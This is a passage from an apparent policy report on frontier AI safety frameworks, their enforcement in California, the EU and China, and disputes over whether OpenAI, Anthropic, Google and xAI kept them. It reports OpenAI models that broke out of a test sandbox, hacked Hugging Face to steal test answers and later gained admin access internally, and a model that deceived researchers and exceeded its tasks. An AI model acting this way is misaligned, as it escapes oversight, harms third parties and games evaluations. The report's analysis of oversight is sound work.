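The less favorable reading is that the compliance text satisfies regulators while the company makes its real decisions under a policy it can change more freely. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the joint document, while the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) used the Preparedness Framework to classify its new model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

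OpenAI's earlier decision to pause some training also fits the Preparedness Framework better than the joint document. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, regardless of plans to release it. The joint document has no explicit rule about training at its highest cyber tier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on another framework, for safety documentation before training runs continue.

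Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework can limit which changes a company must justify by law. Anthropic named the compliance framework as its SB 53 document in December 2025. When it introduced that framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. Anthropic published its reasons, but SB 53's duty to justify material changes within 30 days may not have applied, because the promise was not in the compliance framework.

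However, the separation is incomplete. OpenAI's highest cyber tier describes almost the same ability as the Critical level that Astra reached, so the model would probably be in the legal text's top tier too. The joint document also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployment, and a court might treat those details as part of the promise. SaferAI's researchers point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply if a company falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

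Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 because of the danger of cyberattacks, which its compliance framework covered but its voluntary policy no longer did. This is evidence against simply treating the voluntary policy as the company's real policy and the compliance framework as only a legal document, although it does not show that the compliance framework caused the decision.

On balance, efficiency explains well enough why the companies wrote two documents, but having two leaves some of their most specific promises outside the text they must legally follow. Merging the documents would not necessarily make those promises firmer. Google, for example, has only one framework but can accept weaker security than that framework recommends whenever it judges the protection adequate.

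## Who checks the frameworks, and what can they do?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, restrict their release and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California's attorney general can seek fines, but no state official has to approve a framework. In China, nobody can penalize a company for breaking the AIIA Commitments, although regulators can keep a public chatbot offline if it fails their content tests.

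| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the framework | Anyone, apart from redactions | The AI Office, in full | No framework to read; CAICT has asked signatories for reports |
| What else officials receive or can demand | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, documents by subpoena | Documents, answers, and access to the model, including its weights | A security assessment before a public service launches |
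| What they can impose | Up to $1 million per violation | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of a model | Nothing for a broken pledge; correction or suspension of a service that breaks the filing rules |

### California: one enforcer and a small fine

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that has to write a framework. It is only 0.005% for a company with $20 billion, so a large developer might worry more about the publicity.

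The attorney general also has to find out that something went wrong, and SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections. ARI criticized the law for holding companies to their commitments without any verification. But the attorney general has general powers of investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, 2026, and sued the company on November 16 over a July cyberattack by its AI agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control, about three times as many as it had disclosed publicly.

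The claims that Xinhua lists come from two older areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but Bonta can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework. The older laws may therefore give him more power over a company's behavior than SB 53, which was written for frontier models.

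The Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public doesn't, including regular summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing a summary with the published framework. SB 53 doesn't let the office stop a company from using a model internally, even if the summary is alarming.

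Employees are the other source of information. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the act.

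The second ground is probably easier to use. An employee who knows the company skipped a test it promised in its framework doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. But this protection depends on how specific the framework is. If the company only promised to test "as appropriate", the employee may have no violation to report.

The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Journalists and outside researchers aren't on the list of protected recipients either.

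### The European Commission's powers

The Commission exercises its powers through the AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that these powers took effect a year after the duties did.

Suppose a company's Safety and Security Framework sets its first biological tier at the design of a new pathogen and leaves out help to novices, and the AI Office is not convinced by the company's reasons for the omission. The office can ask for the test results behind that choice. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it.

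Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access for evaluating a model may include its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also have the company switch off logs that would record what they do with the model, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

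In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates these detailed rules to August 10, 2026. No California official has a comparable power under SB 53.

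The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine, each of which requires intent or negligence:

- infringing the act;
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

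Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It normally has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

California's rule is stricter in one respect, because a developer violates SB 53 simply by breaking its own framework. The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that breaks its Safety and Security Framework does not automatically infringe the AI Act. The Commission would have to show that the company also breached a legal duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. Breaking the framework would be useful evidence, but the company could argue that it reduced the risk in another way.

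### The AI Office's first four months

In March 2026, before the powers applied, an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that the larger providers were hesitant to share even the training data summary that the act requires.

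The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. By August, the office expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

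The office sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests about safety, security and how they train their models, according to MLex. The Commission's September list had only 22 signatories, so the office must have written to several companies that hadn't signed.

Signing may still reduce a company's fine, because when the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account the commitments the company made under a code of practice. But the rule doesn't require the Commission to always count those commitments in the company's favor, and the Commission could presumably be harder on a signatory that had ignored them.

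The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build products on others' models, and for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July cyberattack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, although most of those powers only took effect a few weeks after the attack.

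Staffing is a more lasting problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that uses the new powers had 36 people in late July, about one for each company that received a request in August. A full evaluation of one frontier model could occupy many of them, because the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most individual tests. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

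So far, the office is known only to have asked questions. Accounts of its work up to December 2, 2026, mention no fines and no orders to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time, because the office must gather evidence and hear the company before it can fine anyone. But until the office rejects a company's threshold or its reasons for accepting a risk, it will be unclear how much the duty to justify them constrains developers.

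### China's filing rules test something else

A company does not break the law by breaching the AIIA Commitments, ignoring CAICT's 2025 request for a progress report, or departing from the Shanghai or TC260 framework.

The registration and security assessment under the Interim Measures give Chinese regulators a binding check on public AI services. The regulators can also inspect a service and ask the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. If a provider breaks the rules, they can warn it, order corrections and suspend the service.

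This check comes earlier than those in California and the EU, because a Chinese provider can't offer its service to the public until it has completed the filing. A developer in California publishes its transparency report when it releases a model, and a signatory of the EU Code can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

The filing tests mainly concern what the model says. For example, TC260's basic security requirements of February 2024, which preceded the current standard GB/T 45654-2025, required the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as banned political content and discrimination. The provider then tested the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of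 a set it should answer.

The 2024 document advised providers to pay attention to frontier risks: models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or pass mark to this advice, so addressing these risks was not a condition for registration.

A refusal test can't replace a capability evaluation. A model that declines every question about pathogens passes the test, whether or not it could coach a novice successfully. Refusal may be an adequate safeguard for a hosted chatbot, but it offers much less protection once the developer publishes the weights.

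China has a procedure that can stop a launch but doesn't use it to test for catastrophic capabilities. Once reliable tests exist, regulators could add them to this procedure without creating a new approval system.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Governments can also have private auditors check developers. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. The act sets rules for access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish. It also requires a public framework much like the one required in California. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the audit the foundation of the act.

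The Illinois audit could matter outside the state, because the largest developers will probably use the same staff, tests and safety procedures everywhere. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a promised test, the finding may give California's attorney general evidence that would otherwise be hard to get.

California passed two laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, sets standards for their independence and bars anyone unregistered from offering or carrying out an AI audit. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, expert bodies that assess AI systems.

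The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis, describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill in which a seven-member state commission would have written two kinds of standard. The minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standard would have covered the system's risks, the adequacy of its safeguards, and whether the developer had followed its own internal protocols. Even in that version, a company would not have been liable solely for failing to meet a standard.

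Fathom, which promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which the government sets the outcomes that a system must achieve, and licensed organizations compete to verify them. Companies opt in to gain public trust and more legal certainty. Different parties build the model, test it and set the standard. But the developers that most need checking are those that expect to do badly, and they can decline to take part.

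WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The Transparency Coalition, however, says Virginia's law only directs a state commission to study the subject and recommend legislation.

Auditing has long had the problem that companies pay their own auditors. The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The case also shows the weakness of relying on reputation, because the fear of losing it did not stop Andersen from approving the books of a company that was paying its fees.

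If an auditor only checks whether a company has followed its framework, a company with a lax threshold will pass. Anthropic has proposed a broader review for frontier developers. According to the committee's July analysis, an evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the company's overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June 2026, calling for mandatory third-party testing and for the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, as happens with aircraft.

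### California's proposal of November 18, 2026

California's Government Operations Agency has recommended something close to this. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the two auditing laws and convened experts to propose changes to the state's AI safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It asked the experts to consider a way to shut models off but did not yet require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

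The agency published its recommendations on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. They have no legal force. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them, and the table compares them with current law.

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
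| Outside testing | Describe how third parties are used | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours for most incidents; 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |
| Shutdown | No such power | Companies develop verified containment protocols; the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that designs its successor | No specific limit | The state can cap its development and use |

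The shutdown would use several layers of intervention rather than a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). For example, a company might first cut an agent's internet access, then revoke its permissions, and finally stop the model.

The cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If each model helps build a stronger one, people may have less time to test each model and may understand less about how it was made. The cap would be a much more direct restriction than anything in SB 53.

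The most important change under a state standard would be a common baseline. When two developers set different biological thresholds under SB 53, the state can punish each only for breaking its own rule. With a state standard, both would face the same threshold, and an outsider would test whether their models had reached it. Developers in California could then make the same decisions, provided that the standard specified what to do at the threshold. The standard could also be stricter than the EU Code, which lets each company define how much risk is acceptable.

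Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, Newsom's successor, will have to turn the recommendations into law. He has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). SB 53 lost its audits and threshold rules in the legislature, so the eventual bill may be considerably weaker than the proposal.

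### The case against it

Dangerous abilities are still hard to measure, so a state agency may set the baseline too low to matter or so high that it blocks harmless models. But companies already make these decisions under the same uncertainty, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. A baseline that the state revised often would be less risky than one written into statute.

Many of the objections to SB 1047 apply again. KQED reported in 2024 that critics, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, thought the bill would "kill California tech" and discourage companies from investing in large models or sharing open-source software. The open-source objection is strongest against the shutdown power. California could order a company to turn off a model on its own servers, but neither the state nor the company could recall weights that people had already downloaded. Developers might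 stop releasing weights, or the state might have to exempt open-weight models, which would leave a large gap.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered all large models regardless of risk, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. A baseline for all AI companies avoids singling out large models, but it could burden small firms whose products pose no catastrophic risk, unless the requirements increase with the danger.

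An emergency shutdown could also endanger people if hospitals or utilities depended on the model, so officials would need to know who was using it before they gave the order. AI already helps write the code and run the experiments behind new models, so a regulator enforcing the cap on self-improvement would have to decide how much of that work counts as a model designing its successor.

The federal government may also resist. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reported that President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation after an attempt to pass a moratorium through Congress failed. In late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which of the year's AI bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

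## Have companies done what their frameworks say?

Some companies have plainly not done what they said they would. Three Chinese companies promised in the Seoul Commitments to publish frameworks and missed the deadline, and xAI released a model that exceeded a numerical limit the company had set a week earlier. Most of the other disputes are about wording. Critics accused OpenAI several times in 2026 of breaking its own rules. OpenAI says it complied with the law, and no court has ruled on the matter.

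### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level the framework calls for several safeguards, including protections in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections and had therefore violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

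OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra protections only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side, adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI announced in the introduction to the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards".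 Much later in the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the rule was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but it published that reading on the day the stricter one would have delayed a product. It could easily have avoided the problem by rewriting the rule, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI did not publish its joint framework for California and the EU until May, so in February the law probably required it to follow the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

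### The Hugging Face attack and the promise to halt

The next dispute was over a much stronger promise. In July, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an isolated environment while taking a cybersecurity test. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

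Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

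Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, both thought the models appeared to qualify. Johnston also thought OpenAI could disagree, because the flaws the models exploited may not have covered every level of severity. But only the first description refers to every level of severity. Under the second, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was poorly defended, that the attack was not new, or that the models had more guidance than a general goal.

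When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Twelve days before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI had rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, so OpenAI did not consider GPT-5.6 Sol Critical even after the attack. It is less clear how OpenAI rated the unreleased model in July, when the promise to halt would have applied.

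OpenAI paused some training that summer, and it says it significantly strengthened its protections before releasing Astra. Both steps are consistent with the promise. The rule was meant to ensure that the company specified its safeguards for the Critical level before it continued developing Astra, and outsiders still can't tell whether it did.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's defense from February, because the July models reportedly worked on their own for days and the company could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the protections against misaligned models were now. By then, however, the joint framework had become OpenAI's SB 53 document, so even if OpenAI had ignored its promise to halt, it might have broken only a voluntary policy.

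### Three releases without risk tiers

Within four months, there was a dispute over the joint framework too. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of these models in any of the framework's four categories, and that none of the system cards had a section on those categories. OpenAI had instead rated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

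OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and described the joint framework as explaining how its practices align with the law.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense on the narrow question of the missing tiers. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category, but OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but did not expressly promise to publish a tier. The company may have assigned tiers internally and published its findings in another form.

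For cyber risk, readers can nearly work out Astra's tier for themselves from its Critical rating.

OpenAI wrote in the joint framework that it "currently" estimates how likely and how severe loss of control is, but its Preparedness Framework has no category for it. The nearest one is AI self-improvement, which the joint framework lists as one possible source of the risk. OpenAI reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. But the loss-of-control tiers depend partly on whether a model can deceive its developers or evade monitoring, which that rating does not establish.

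The Midas Project's best argument may be that SB 53 requires each transparency report to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and left out the result, it may have breached that requirement regardless of what its framework promised about tiers. If it made no assessment, it failed to do something it said it currently does. OpenAI could answer that it discussed the relevant tests elsewhere in its system cards, and a court would then have to decide how much detail a summary needs.

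### California's lawsuit

The attorney general has brought no publicly known SB 53 case over the three releases. In September, Rob Bonta's office said it was investigating the Hugging Face incident and monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not mention SB 53, but it cites the unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case.

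California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. He says the company told the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards for those tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. Other OpenAI agents later gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

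An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) has the full statement. Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

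OpenAI disputes these allegations. If Bonta can prove them, they are more serious than a missing tier, because they concern what the company did during testing rather than how it labeled the result. They also show a limit of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, which promised little about models the company uses only internally. A prosecutor challenging unsafe testing therefore has good reason to rely on older law.

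### Did a framework stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, two weeks after the Midas Project's allegation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, where it would do more complex work with less human help (The News International (2026), *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions that went beyond its tasks (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

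The joint framework forbids deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk, so it could have required this decision. If OpenAI judged the risk from GPT-6.1 Astra unacceptable, it had to hold the model back or fix it.

It isn't clear that OpenAI made that judgment. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, which could refer to either framework or to an ordinary release checklist. The loss-of-control tiers would not have resolved the question, because they rank what a model can do, and these tests revealed how this one behaved.

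OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that opens applications without permission, and the company was under investigation for an attack by agents. The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a leading developer's release, but weaker evidence that a written framework stopped this one.

### Anthropic changed its rule

Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, before any public case in which it would have had to keep it, so nobody has shown that it broke the promise. The company published its reasons for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also explained them, writing that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

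Karnofsky's point is a problem for any strict framework. If a biological test gives an unclear result, and a finding of "threshold crossed" would stop work on the company's main product for months, the people interpreting the test have a strong reason to find that the model falls just short. A softer rule makes it easier to interpret the test honestly, but it also means that less happens when the model is found to have crossed the threshold.

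Gallagher is harsher about Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher says Anthropic wrote the framework to be easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find that the company did.

The voluntary policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic had done what the policy required by publishing a regular Risk Report in August. But METR, which had separately examined internal data on the company's progress, said in November that the report understated the acceleration, which was an important part of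 its content.

### Google and xAI

Whether Google has followed its Frontier Safety Framework depends on when an updated model counts as new. Under the framework, Google evaluates an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

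When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, the public used it for seven days while Google cited an assessment of its predecessor. The inference is plausible but unproven, and a score on abstract puzzles is weak evidence about biological or cyber risk. Google's tests may well have been adequate, but it did not publish them in time for anyone to check.

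xAI left less room for argument. In August 2025, it published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe to be false. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only chats.

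A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest because of the rule, or it may just have trained the model until it passed this particular test. The score alone doesn't show which. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model, so any commitment the company broke was voluntary.

SpaceXAI, which now develops the Grok models, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The Midas Project argued that the company may have violated California law by not publishing transparency documents for the release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. If the documents were missing and the model was covered by the law, this would be a simpler violation than anything alleged against OpenAI, because nobody would have to interpret a framework to establish it.

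### What Chinese developers did

All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and Zhipu still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Anyone can verify that they broke this promise, but companies outside China broke it too. Mistral AI had not published a framework either, and xAI published its first complete one six months late.

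Other conduct by Chinese developers looks more careful, but its connection to a pledge is looser.

| What happened | Closest promise | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 | AIIA: take "appropriate" measures for open releases; Seoul: keep severe risks within thresholds | Consistent with both, but neither calls for a staged release and Zhipu has published no thresholds |
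| DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4 Pro | AIIA: expert red-teaming and disclosure of limitations | Fits the pledge, which does not require outsiders |
| CAICT tested 15 code-generating models in 2025 | None; CAICT drafted the AIIA Commitments but is not a developer | Shows official interest, not company compliance |
| Concordia AI monitored frontier models in 2026 | None | Measures the models' risks, not whether developers kept promises |

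GLM-5.3 is the most interesting of these, because Zhipu gave something up by withholding the weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. One would expect this of a signatory to the Seoul text. But Zhipu has not published what evaluation result would have made it keep the weights private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the evaluations could have prevented the release or only delayed it.

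DeepSeek paid for the tests in its assessment, and the published results were unflattering. It had never promised to publish a framework, so in this respect it was more open than its promises required.

CAICT's tests are harder to use because it withheld the names of the two models it rated high risk. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the developers fixed the models, and a company with a poor result faces no public pressure to act. Even with the names, nobody could call a high rating a breach of the AIIA Commitments that the developers had signed, because the commitments contain no thresholds.

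Concordia AI's monitoring has a similar limitation. It found in the summer of 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold, but this would be evidence of a breach only if their developers had promised to act at that threshold, and most Chinese developers have not. It is also hard to credit measures that a company takes on its own to a pledge. Moonshot AI has not signed the AIIA Commitments, so any limits it places on the use of its models for cyberattacks cannot be attributed to them. ByteDance's cloud arm did sign, and a safety department at ByteDance would match the promise to set up specialized teams. But large technology companies also create such departments to satisfy China's content rules, so having one would be weak evidence that ByteDance is addressing severe risks.

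### What outsiders can infer

Anyone can check online whether a framework exists, when a company changed it, and whether a system card covers a particular risk. The Midas Project built most of its cases this way. Checking is much easier when a commitment is numerical. Critics of xAI only had to compare 71.9% with 50%, while critics of OpenAI are still arguing about what "appropriate and practicable" means.

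Public documents are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. Readers of the GPT-5.6 system card on July 9 could not have known that OpenAI's monitoring would miss an attack lasting more than two days. California's investigators had to use legal powers to learn how many loss-of-control incidents OpenAI had not made public. METR had seen internal data on Anthropic's progress that ordinary readers of the August report had not.

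Companies' motives are even harder to establish. To credit a framework with stopping or delaying a release, an outsider would want to see a rule written before the test, the test result, and a decision that cites the rule. The public has the decision and press accounts of the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the decision and a general reason for GLM-5.3. Neither developer has published the link between the result and a rule.

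A count of alleged breaches does not show which companies are most careful. OpenAI and xAI appear often in these disputes partly because they published promises specific enough to test. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no framework by June 2026, so no watchdog could accuse them of breaking one.

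## Do duties to write a safety plan change conduct in other industries?

Sometimes they do. In the 1990s, American factories cut their toxic releases more in states that required them to write pollution-prevention plans than in other states. Meat carried less Salmonella after the government required processors to plan for contamination, although many of the plans had serious gaps.

Some laws require a firm to analyze its own risks and plan how to control them, but leave most of the plan's content to the firm. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this kind of law its name. SB 53 works this way, and so does the EU Code for companies that sign it.

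Suppose a regulator wants to protect workers from a toxic gas. It could order every plant to install a particular ventilation system, which is technology-based regulation. It could cap the concentration of gas in the air, which is performance-based regulation. Or it could require each plant to work out where gas could escape and write its own procedures to prevent leaks, which is management-based regulation.

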